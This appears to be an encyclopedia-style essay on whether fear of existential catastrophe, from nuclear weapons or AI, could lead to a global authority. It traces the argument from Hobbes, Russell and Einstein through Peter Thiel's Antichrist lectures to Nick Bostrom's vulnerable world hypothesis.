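# Fear of existential risk as a justification for a global authority

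## The argument and its six steps

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently and drastically loses its potential. Since 1945 writers have disagreed about whether fear of such a catastrophe, first from nuclear war and later from artificial intelligence (AI), could lead people to accept a global authority, meaning a body that can make and enforce decisions binding on all states. In the worried version of the argument, people come to believe that some new technology could end civilisation. No single government can keep them safe from it, because a bomb or a dangerous AI could come from anywhere. So they accept a worldwide body with powers they would refuse in calmer times, such as inspecting any laboratory or banning a whole line of research. That body has no rivals, and nobody can get rid of it. Its officials treat every new invention as a possible disaster, so technology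 slows. People end up with a regime at least as bad as the danger that made them agree to it.

The investor Peter Thiel makes a current version of the argument when he warns about a one-world state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has the opposite worry, that some inventions may be too dangerous to handle without far more surveillance and global governance. The argument predates both men. C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, published most of it in July 1958 in the newspaper series *Is Progress Possible?* (Snow, Lewis and colleagues, 1958). Lewis described "a desperate need; hunger, sickness, and the dread of war" and a worldwide government of experts, which seemed the only thing able to meet it. He called the exchange a "terrible bargain" but did not blame anyone for making it. Religion & Liberty Online quotes a shorter form, in which the offer in every age is "Give up your freedom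 and I will make you safe".

The argument breaks into six steps:

1. Belief: people come to think that a catastrophe threatens.
2. Consent: fear makes them accept powers they would otherwise refuse.
3. Transfer: those powers go to a global body and not to states.
4. Permanence: the body does not give the powers back.
5. Stagnation: technological progress slows.
6. Balance: the result is as bad as the danger, or worse.

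Belief, consent, transfer and permanence form a chain that fails if any one of them fails. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 24%. That is far from inevitable, but still high for an outcome that nobody could undo. Stagnation is less essential, since a regime could be terrible without it. Lewis left it out and expected the new rulers to apply science as widely as they could. Balance is partly a judgement about what matters, so history alone cannot settle it.

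### The bargain before and after 1945

The oldest well-known form of the trade comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people without a common power over them live in fear of one another. Each therefore agrees with all the others to give up the right to govern himself to one man or assembly, and to "authorise all his actions". In return they get peace at home and defence against enemies abroad. Fear of one another drives people into the agreement, and terror of the sovereign's strength then holds them to it.

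Hobbes did not think that states had to strike the same bargain with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains that he considered a world of many sovereigns less miserable for ordinary people than a world of lone individuals, because each state protects the work and livelihood of its subjects. He thought leagues between states could be useful, but saw much less reason for a single sovereign over all of them. His view assumes that war does little enough damage for subjects to mostly carry on with their lives while their rulers fight.

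The atomic bomb put it in doubt. The political theorist Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that such weapons leave states as exposed as individuals are in Hobbes's state of nature. Alexander Wendt, another theorist, drew the conclusion that states now have the same reason to submit to a common power. (Deudney has since called the world state impractical, and prefers a system in which states restrain one another with no ruler on top.)

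The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who reasoned this way within days of Hiroshima. The Bertrand Russell Research Centre has published the manuscript of an article that Russell was writing by 9 August 1945. "Either war or civilization must end", Russell wrote, and for war to end, an international authority must have the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium and an army strong enough to guard both. A few lines later Russell already doubted the transfer step, calling the scheme Utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to pool its weapons.

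In 1945, a human invention could plausibly end civilisation for the first time. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from asteroids and comets, and none that people could do anything about. Bostrom dates the first man-made one to the first atomic test, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. A much greater risk came later, as the American and Soviet arsenals grew.

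Albert Einstein argued for a world government in autumn 1945 because he feared a catastrophe much smaller than extinction. He made the case in an *Atlantic Monthly* article, which the journalist Raymond Swing ghost-wrote, according to Time's *International*. In a newspaper reprint held by the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Einstein says that the bomb changed the problem of war in quantity, not in kind. He says an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but would leave enough thinking people and enough books to start again. By the strict definition, that is not an existential risk, because humanity would recover.

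### How much authority is a global authority?

People on both sides use "global governance" and "world government" loosely, which makes the transfer step look easier or harder than it is. Global governance covers any arrangement by which states handle shared problems, from voluntary treaties to binding control. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the term for cooperation without coercion, such as networks of national regulators who share information.

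World government means a global authority with general powers to make, judge and enforce law, like those of a state. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, asks for at least four features:

- compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, according to law
- complete disarmament of states and regions
- a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws
- some form of central leadership

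No existing authority comes close to this. A global authority could also be much narrower. Russell's would have dealt only with bombs and uranium, but he also expected it to be irresistible, which suggests that a narrow remit does not guarantee limited power.

Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, added a more abstract term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The definition already contains much of the permanence step, because anyone who calls a future body a singleton has assumed that nobody can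 overthrow it, which is one of the things the argument is supposed to show.

A recent political example shows how quickly people conflate the terms. In February 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in Delhi that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. The next sentence in Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, is about "bureaucracies and centralized control". Some global governance would involve both, but a network of regulators in Slaughter's sense would have no centre, so an objection to a world state is not by itself an objection to such a network.

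### Where each step could fail

International relations has a theory of how belief turns into consent. It is called securitisation, and scholars know its founders, chiefly Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, as the Copenhagen School. They developed it, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) recounts, in response to arguments in the 1990s over what "security" means. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the process in parts. A political actor presents something as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the nation. The actor then calls for urgent measures outside normal politics. An audience accepts the claim or turns it down. (The word "existential" in this literature refers to the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect, so a threat to one state can qualify.)

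The theory describes how people come to treat a danger as a matter of survival, whether or not the danger is real. Pointing out that somebody has securitised AI is therefore no argument that AI is safe.

Frightening language also doesn't always win the audience's consent, as environmental crises show. According to an essay at E-International Relations, speakers have described these crises in apocalyptic terms for years, but politicians have seldom taken extraordinary measures, partly because doing so is politically risky for them. The argument fails here at the consent step, even though at least some of the belief is in place.

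Even if fear makes the public consent to a stronger authority, people may give more power to their own government rather than to a global body. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed twenty-five American statements about AI from government, technical organisations and the press. The technical organisations tended to describe a threat to all of humanity, a framing known in securitisation theory as macrosecuritisation, while government bodies talked more about national security. The two framings can coexist, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find that the national one often hinders the global one, because competition between states undermines the coordination needed to address a shared danger.

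Transfer can also be global only in name. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry that a programme to protect "humanity" could legitimise "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". In practice, a few powerful states and their security officials would make the choices. This seems to me the more realistic danger of the two, since it needs no founding treaty and the strongest countries would not have to surrender sovereignty.

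The argument that a global authority would be permanent rests on what happens to bad governments now. A state that ruins its economy or oppresses its people may lose ground to competitors or be invaded by neighbours. Some of its people leave, and those who stay can see better societies elsewhere and copy them. Bostrom points out that none of these checks would work under a bad singleton, and that surveillance technology might make one "perpetually stable". Ilya Somin's central point in the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* is that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". These are good reasons to think that a global body would be harder to remove than a national one, but they are not evidence that its officials would refuse to give powers back. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside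 it.

In a 1958 letter replying to Lewis, the physicist Joseph Rotblat gave a different reason for making the authority permanent, perhaps without meaning to. He argued that even if governments destroyed every nuclear weapon, they would still know how to make them and could soon rebuild their stockpiles in a new war. If the danger lasts for the rest of history, an authority that exists to contain it would never finish its job.

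Permanent stagnation is different from a delay in progress. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) counts permanent stagnation as an existential risk, and gives as one example a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A body set up to prevent one existential catastrophe could therefore become another. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry also names permanent global totalitarianism next to extinction. A temporary delay is not an existential risk on Bostrom's reckoning, which treats even several million years as brief, provided that humanity ends up on a good path. Most people care about much shorter delays, for example in finding a cure for a disease, but those should be weighed as ordinary harms.

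The remaining step is to weigh the danger of a global authority against the danger it is meant to prevent. Einstein said he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. Lewis cared "far more how humanity lives than how long", and Kant's objection that a universal monarchy would end in despotism also weighs against a global authority. The disagreement is only partly about probabilities. What counts as an existential catastrophe is also a little unclear. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds several workable definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value.

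### A forecast, a moral claim and a charge about motive

People who make or attack the argument often conflate three claims. The first is a forecast that fear will bring about a global authority. The second is a moral claim that the danger would justify one, which critics deny. The third is an accusation that those who spread the fear want the power.

The forecast, the critics' moral claim and the charge about motive can each be true while the other two are false. Under Einstein's plan, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would commit all their military strength to a world government. Only the forecast is true if fear pushes the three countries into signing, the government keeps the peace with tolerable drawbacks, and Einstein has no wish to rule. Only the moral claim is true if nobody is frightened enough to sign and Einstein wanted only peace, but the government would have been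 worse than the danger. Only the charge about motive is true if Einstein secretly hoped to rule, but he frightened nobody and the government would have been well worth having.

The charge about motive is the easiest to make but the hardest to prove. Lewis thought that would-be tyrants always exploit whatever "the hopes and fears of that age render most potent". John Robb, a present-day commentator, similarly complains in *Existential Risk?* that people invoke existential risk, from AI to politics, to justify "absolute levels of centralized control". There is evidence that some people have wanted to use fear for political ends. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, in an early essay on the bomb that *Providence* republished as *The Atomic Issue* (2020), described scientists who hoped to use the worldwide fear of it to create a better world order. Einstein wrote openly that the bomb might "intimidate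 the human race" into an order that it would not otherwise create.

But wanting fear to change politics is different from wanting to rule, and neither Niebuhr's report nor Einstein's article is evidence of a wish to rule. Even if the motive were bad, the bomb would be just as dangerous. Lewis had dismissed the hydrogen bomb as a red herring, and Rotblat, in his letter, called this perhaps the worst example of hiding one's head in the sand.

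## Peter Thiel's warning about a one-world state

Peter Thiel warns that fear of catastrophe could bring about a world state, and he thinks people should worry more about that state than about the catastrophe. He has also recently accused particular public figures of exploiting the fear. Thiel co-founded PayPal, made the first outside investment in Facebook, and co-founded and chairs Palantir, which sells data-analysis and surveillance software to governments. He expresses the warning in terms of Christian prophecy, with the Antichrist as the ruler of the world state.

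### The Antichrist and "peace and safety"

In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a final tyrant who rules the world for a short time before Christ defeats him and history ends. The Bible has no single account of him. The book of Daniel has a vision of a last king who rises after ten others and subdues three of them, the First Letter of John mentions "many antichrists", and Paul wrote to the Christians of Thessalonica about a "man of sin". Early theologians merged these figures into one, and later Christians repeatedly identified their enemies as the Antichrist. *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay that Thiel and a co-author published in First Things in November 2025, includes Nero, various popes, Napoleon and Franklin Roosevelt among the suspects.

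In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Thiel said the Antichrist could be a type of person who recurs through history, a system such as communism, or one last dictator. His political argument depends only on the Antichrist as a system, so readers who don't believe in prophecy can still follow it.

The slogan "peace and safety" comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which warns that sudden destruction will follow when people say those words. Thiel, who has nothing against peace or safety, argues that promising them "gets you way more than it would have in 1750", because the alternative is now the end of everything.

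Thiel also uses *katechon*, a Greek word from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, for whatever restrains the Antichrist and delays his arrival. Paul does not identify it. Thiel thinks anti-communism served as this restraint during the Cold War. He calls the United States a natural candidate for both restrainer and Antichrist, since it leads both globalisation and the resistance to the bad kinds of globalisation.

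### From Stanford to Nashville

Bradley Onishi, a scholar of religion who follows Thiel's ideas, told Gazetteer SF that Thiel had already presented the argument at Hoover in 2019 and at Oxford in 2023. The October 2024 interview is still the fullest public statement of Thiel's reasoning.

In June 2025 Thiel repeated the core of this warning to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist. Thiel said that "one-world governance" is the default political answer to existential risks. Joe Lonsdale, a friend of Thiel's and fellow Palantir co-founder, quotes the passage with approval in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Thiel also asked people who talk about existential risks to add a totalitarian world state to the list, calling it "another type of a bad singularity", according to The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*.

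The remarks about AI safety researchers and climate activists became national news that autumn. Thiel gave four off-the-record lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, organised by a Christian nonprofit, the ACTS 17 Collective, as Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* (2025) reported beforehand. The libertarian magazine Reason obtained leaked recordings, and its *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes the main passages. Thiel said that this century's Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and that the Antichrist's "legionnaires" are people like the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who "argue for world government to stop science". This is at best a loose summary of Bostrom's views.

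*Voyages to the End of the World*, which followed in November, is a literary essay about four works of fiction, from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) to the Japanese comic *One Piece*. Thiel and his co-author read Bacon's story as one in which science gives the Antichrist the means to conquer the planet. They argue that after the atomic bomb, fear of science became the way to power instead.

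Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro (2026) reports that Thiel now said in Rome that the greatest risk was an "unjust peace", in which people give up their freedom for stability, rather than total war or a world government. Thiel thought global war unlikely and gave a just peace less than an even chance, which left an unjust peace as the most probable outcome. This forecast is weaker and more plausible than that of a one-world state, because a few strong governments could impose an unjust peace without a worldwide body.

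At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, Thiel said that Pope Leo XIV was inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, CNN). The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, came out in First Things in July. In it, Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times. They think Benedict suspected that the Antichrist was Hans Küng, a liberal theologian and former colleague at the University of Tübingen. Küng promoted a "World Ethos", a common ethic for all religions meant to bring about world peace.

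That essay mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that frighten the young, and never mentions AI regulation. Yet Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, wrote in Fortune that the essay's Antichrist was "a tech and climate regulator", and put Thunberg and Yudkowsky at the centre of the theory, though they come from Thiel's lectures, not the essay. Küng's project is also a poor example of a global authority, since nobody would have enforced it.

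Thiel did attack regulation by name in Nashville, where he spoke on four Mondays in September and October 2026. Smiley (2026), who attended, reports in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that guards took away even paper notebooks and Bibles. Politico still obtained recordings of two evenings, which Tuddenham (2026) summarises in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*. Thiel claimed that Barack Obama and the pope know that AI is unpopular and want to share in the benefit, and that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, has "brainwashed" many people who work on AI.

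### The plot hole

Thiel's reasoning starts from two works of fiction. In *A Short Story of the Antichrist* (1900), the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov imagined a brilliant humanitarian who comes to rule the world from a united Europe. A few years later, the English priest Robert Hugh Benson told a similar story in *Lord of the World*, whose villain becomes President of Europe and then of the world. Thiel admires both books but told the Hoover Institution that they share a plot hole: the tyrant gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember, yet everybody submits to him.

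Thiel thinks conditions after 1945 supply the missing explanation for how someone could come to rule the world. Readers in 1900 could not imagine weapons that might end civilisation. Once people can imagine them, a would-be ruler can talk constantly about Armageddon and offer to save everyone from it. Thiel fairly calls this a "speculative thesis".

The hole in Solovyov's plot is smaller than Thiel suggests. His ruler writes a best-seller called *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*, which Thiel and Wolfe themselves describe at length in their July essay. He then offers each branch of Christianity what it has always wanted, and most members accept. People consent out of gratitude and hope. They could do so without any apparent existential risk, so fear is one of several reasons people might consent.

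Fear of a weapon also doesn't explain the transfer step, in which power goes to a global body. *Voyages to the End of the World* contains a good reason to doubt that it would. Thiel and his co-author discuss Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions of people in New York, and the Americans and Soviets respond by founding a world government. They compare Moore with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who doubted that humanity could unite politically "because it has no enemy, at least not on this planet". People who fear nuclear war fear other countries, which gives them a reason to arm. An AI that nobody controlled would be more like Moore's alien. But in his complaint at Aspen, Thiel treats AI as a contest with China, and on that view fear of AI also gives countries a reason to arm.

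*Reason* compares Thiel's warning with *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that emergencies enlarge the state. Higgs's book supports Thiel better than the novels do on whether frightened people would consent to a more powerful government. But it doesn't show that countries would transfer power to a global authority, because Higgs was writing about the American government.

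### One world or none

After Hiroshima, supporters of world government used the slogan "one world or none", which was also the title of a 1946 film. Thiel objects that the slogan presents these as the only two options, so anyone who rejects "none" has to accept "one world". He prefers to ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?", which describes the same outcomes but makes both sound terrible, so the listener looks for a third.

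Renaming the options does not change which ones exist, though. It also settles the balance step in advance, because it leaves out a decent and limited world federation, which cannot be the Antichrist. Thiel's wording makes it hard even to state Einstein's position that a world government was the lesser danger.

Thiel is right on the main point. The world has gone eighty years with neither a world government nor a nuclear war, so the slogan was false, at least for that long. But those years also count against his forecast, because people have feared Armageddon throughout and no world state has resulted. Thiel can reply that anti-communism held it back until 1989, but that doesn't explain the more than three decades since.

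### No outside and no growth

Thiel objects to the world state itself because it would have "no outside". He borrows the Victorian historian Lord Acton's idea that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and adds his own argument that a world state would be the largest possible crowd, and so the largest possible bubble, with nobody outside it to notice the mistake. He also expects high taxes. An American who dislikes California's taxes can move to Texas, but a world state would be "like East Germany with no escape".

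Thiel's interviewer, Peter Robinson, raised a reply from the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who wants large governments that leave each problem to the smallest unit able to solve it. Thiel answered that some problems cannot be left to smaller units. If people treat climate change or nuclear weapons as absolute emergencies, no city council will get to decide about them. This is a strong answer about powers over those two problems, but he gave no reason why a body that controlled uranium would also set income tax.

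In San Francisco, Thiel argued that part of the system already exists. He listed tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and complained that American citizens can no longer escape taxation anywhere. These measures do make it harder to escape a government's reach, but national governments, chiefly the American one, imposed them without a world state. The examples fit the "unjust peace" of the Rome lectures much better than they fit a single global authority.

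Thiel's case also rests on growth. He accepts that new technologies are dangerous but thinks "it's even more dangerous not to do them". His intuition, a reasonable one, is that in a society with zero growth, one person can gain only if another loses, so politics becomes nastier and then more autocratic. His argument is weaker in linking control of a dangerous technology to the end of growth. A limit on the largest AI systems would not stop anyone from building houses or power stations. Thiel's best reply is that progress outside computing has been slow for decades (he likes to say that we wanted flying cars and got 140 characters), so the world can't spare one of the few fields still moving fast.

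Thiel also notes in passing that in the biblical order of events, the Antichrist comes first and Armageddon still follows. A world government might take everyone's freedom and still fail to prevent disaster, so that "somehow the AI still goes mad". This possibility matters in judging the bargain, since people would have given up their freedom without getting the safety they were promised. A single authority could also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Whether that is worse than having two hundred governments, each free to make its own mistake, depends on the technology. If one lapse anywhere is enough for disaster, two hundred governments are more dangerous because any of them could cause it.

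### The argument from neglect

Thiel told Hoover that newspapers discuss Armageddon every day and nobody finds it odd, but that people ask what planet you are from if you mention the Antichrist. He infers that people leave the world state off the usual list of existential risks because they regard it as the cure for the others. He says both dangers deserve worry, but that people should be "way more worried about the Antichrist" because nobody worries about it now.

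Part of this argument is sound. People who favor a solution tend to play down its drawbacks, and someone who thinks only a world authority can prevent nuclear war has a motive not to dwell on the risk of tyranny. But the fact that people neglect a risk does not by itself show that the risk is important.

The value of working on a danger is roughly its probability multiplied by how bad it would be and by how much the extra work would reduce the risk. Neglect raises only the third factor, because the first people to study a problem can usually do more than the thousandth. Suppose, for illustration, that a permanent world tyranny has a 1-in-1,000 chance and an AI catastrophe a 1-in-20 chance, and that they are equally bad. Because the AI catastrophe is fifty times as likely, a year's work on the tyranny would have to remove fifty times as large a share of the risk to do as much good. If the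 two were equally likely, work on the neglected danger would do far more good. So Thiel needs a separate reason to think a world state is likely, and the only one he has is the fear mechanism.

The premise is doubtful too, because plenty of people worry about totalitarianism, even if the word "Antichrist" sounds strange to secular people. Bostrom, one of the supposed legionnaires, had published his worries about a bad singleton twenty years before the San Francisco lectures. The religious version of the worry also has a mass audience. In USC Dornsife's article on Thiel, a writer who grew up with end-times preaching recalls *A Thief in the Night* and the *Left Behind* series, which dramatised secret police and global control. By February 2026 the worry had also reached the government best placed to act on it, with the White House rejecting global governance of AI outright.

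Thiel sometimes goes further and treats the lack of discussion about the Antichrist as evidence that he is near. Both First Things essays mention that earlier Christians would have interpreted it the same way. By that reasoning, the publicity around the lectures should be reassuring, but Thiel has not drawn that conclusion.

### Palantir and the charge of self-interest

Many critics have said that Thiel's Antichrist resembles his regulators. Arc, a magazine about religion and politics, summarized his San Francisco lectures as the claim that the Antichrist is "anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel". Lichtenberg finds the convenience of this resemblance "too perfect to ignore", but grants that Thiel is a serious thinker and may be sincere.

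A financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false. It is also a weaker guide to someone's position than the critics assume. Tuddenham notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. All three have a great deal of money in AI. Thiel could answer that large companies sometimes like rules that burden smaller rivals, but that would also be a guess, this time about the motives of those who want a slowdown.

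Palantir raises a harder problem, which would remain even if Thiel's motives were perfect. He says that a world state would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop people from building dangerous AI. Such a state would need someone to supply the software, and Douthat suggested to Thiel that Palantir's technology could be a tool for the Antichrist. Spadaro similarly complains that Thiel helps to build the systems a totalitarian power would rely on.

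The reply most consistent with the rest of Thiel's thinking would be that a strong West restrains any would-be world ruler, so it needs good tools. But he also says that America could become such a ruler itself, and the software would still work if it did. Anyone who believes both claims should want tight limits on government surveillance now, and a warning about the Antichrist would be a natural place to ask for them.

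Lichtenberg also charges that casting people who want to regulate AI as legionnaires of the Antichrist prevents debate about whether a particular rule is any good. Thiel has a partial defence, because on Lichtenberg's own account the legionnaires are naive and don't know whom they serve. It is harder to defend his remarks in Nashville, where he said the pope had taken up AI to distract from the Church's child abuse scandals. Even if that were true, it would have no bearing on whether AI needs rules. Thiel's complaint about Obama also fails to explain how power would pass to a global authority. Obama had urged the Democrats to develop a plan for AI, which would be an American policy under American law that voters could repeal.

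### Catholic replies

The Rome lectures drew the most detailed religious criticism. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who has advised two popes on technology, published an essay that weekend calling Thiel a heretic against the liberal consensus. Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026) quotes his explanation that Thiel challenges "the very foundations of civil coexistence". Thiel later wrote that a priest had wondered whether to burn him at the stake. Benanti's title did ask that, but Yuin Labs explains that the question is a French literary formula that signals a serious reading and goes back to Simone de Beauvoir's essay on the Marquis de Sade.

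A writer in *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, said that Thiel "does not believe humanity can be redeemed" and would replace democracy with rule by an elite that guards everyone else against the Antichrist. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports this criticism along with a more practical objection from Italian members of parliament, who wanted to know what contracts their government had with Palantir. The European Conservative was less hostile and thought the leaks had turned "a serious lecture series" into a supposed conspiracy against the pope.

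Spadaro gives the best of the theological replies because he concedes the most. He agrees that technology could become an instrument of total control, that a peace can hide injustice, and that Thiel takes biblical apocalypse more seriously than many Christians do. But he objects that Thiel's categories "always point in the same direction", so that anyone who slows technology down is preparing the way for the Antichrist and anyone who speeds it up is resisting him. He also objects that Thiel treats the poor as a side effect of the system, when Christians should judge history from the standpoint of the poor. A secular reader can set aside that last objection, but the first applies to any theory that could never give its author a reason to slow down.

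Solovyov's ending is also awkward for Thiel. The Antichrist falls after an old monk, Elder John, asks him what he believes about Christ and he cannot answer. A small group refuses the Antichrist's bargain and wins. This supports Thiel's call for people to refuse, but nobody in the story defeats the tyrant through faster technological progress.

Pope Leo set out his own position in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, released in May 2026. According to Common Dreams, he says in it that AI heightens the "risk of dehumanization" and calls for strict regulation of the technology. Separate states could each regulate AI strictly under their own laws, so Thiel would have to show how such regulation leads to a world state.

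### The third way

If the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon is false, Thiel should be able to say something about the alternative. *Voyages to the End of the World* ends by predicting that *One Piece*'s author "must reveal a narrow, third way". In San Francisco, Thiel declined to give a "systematic formula" and told the audience to think for themselves. Reason considered this perhaps the most libertarian thing about the lectures. Thiel's Nashville series lasted about six hours, but Motycka writes in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that it "never actually delivered his goods".

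Although a warning can be useful without a plan, Thiel's needs a plan for preventing nuclear war or a runaway AI because he agrees that such dangers are real. Telling people to avoid a world state doesn't help them avoid either one, and people who fear them will keep listening to whoever does have a plan.

The Catholic Herald (2026) inferred that Thiel wants a world of several powers "kept safely stable by a Western hegemony", with technological progress to hold off the tyrannical state. The weakness of this position is that people outside the West might see the hegemony as the unjust peace that Thiel warned about in Rome.

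Thiel's most practical suggestion comes from the Hoover interview, in a discussion of trade. He does not want to end globalisation. He thinks countries should negotiate treaties, but through people who don't believe in free trade and will hold out over every clause. The same advice would suit an AI treaty. Countries would send negotiators who distrust global bodies and insist on narrow powers and a way out. However, this would mean accepting some international control of AI, and Thiel has not said how he would tell an acceptable treaty from the beginning of a world state.

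## Nick Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance

Thiel put Nick Bostrom among the people who want a world government to stop science. Bostrom's fullest discussion of global control is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), a paper in *Global Policy*. He argues that some future invention might devastate civilisation unless states could watch their citizens far more closely and a global body could make all states cooperate. In his view, these powers would make it safe for science to continue, which is nearly the opposite of Thiel's description.

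### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. People can't return a ball to the urn because they can't un-invent a technology.

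To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom changes one fact about physics. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the scenario he calls "easy nukes", anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

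Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and others would soon have the same idea. If the American government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would guess right. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build another bomb.

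Intuition is a poor guide to which inventions are possible. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, predicted that the atomic bomb would "never go off". Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there until chemists learned to make some oxygen and a hot spark. One of them could then start a blaze that burned across the planet, since magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows why a long safe history may prove little, since the inhabitants would have been safe only because they didn't know the chemistry.

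### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated exactly, it holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world has "sufficiently" left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

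- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to rule out a crime by a lone person or small group, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are involved.
- Diverse motivations: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

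Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the 2019 population was about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent at most, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

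This level of harm is far short of an existential risk, because humanity could recover from it. Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he wants to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance or world government, and he thinks most people would change their minds well before extinction was at stake. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to believe, but it also weakens the case for any irreversible remedy.

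### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the dangers by what goes wrong, because the remedy depends on it.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would prevent disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | An invention has a hidden flaw, and responsible people use it in good faith | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" | Neither power reliably; more caution might help |
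| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, plus global governance if any state refuses to police |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |

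A Type 0 catastrophe could have happened during the development of nuclear weapons. In 1945, American scientists correctly calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the mistake came in the later calculation. A world government would not have helped much here, since its physicists could have made the same error.

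The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create a Type 1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that some group would do it within a few years.

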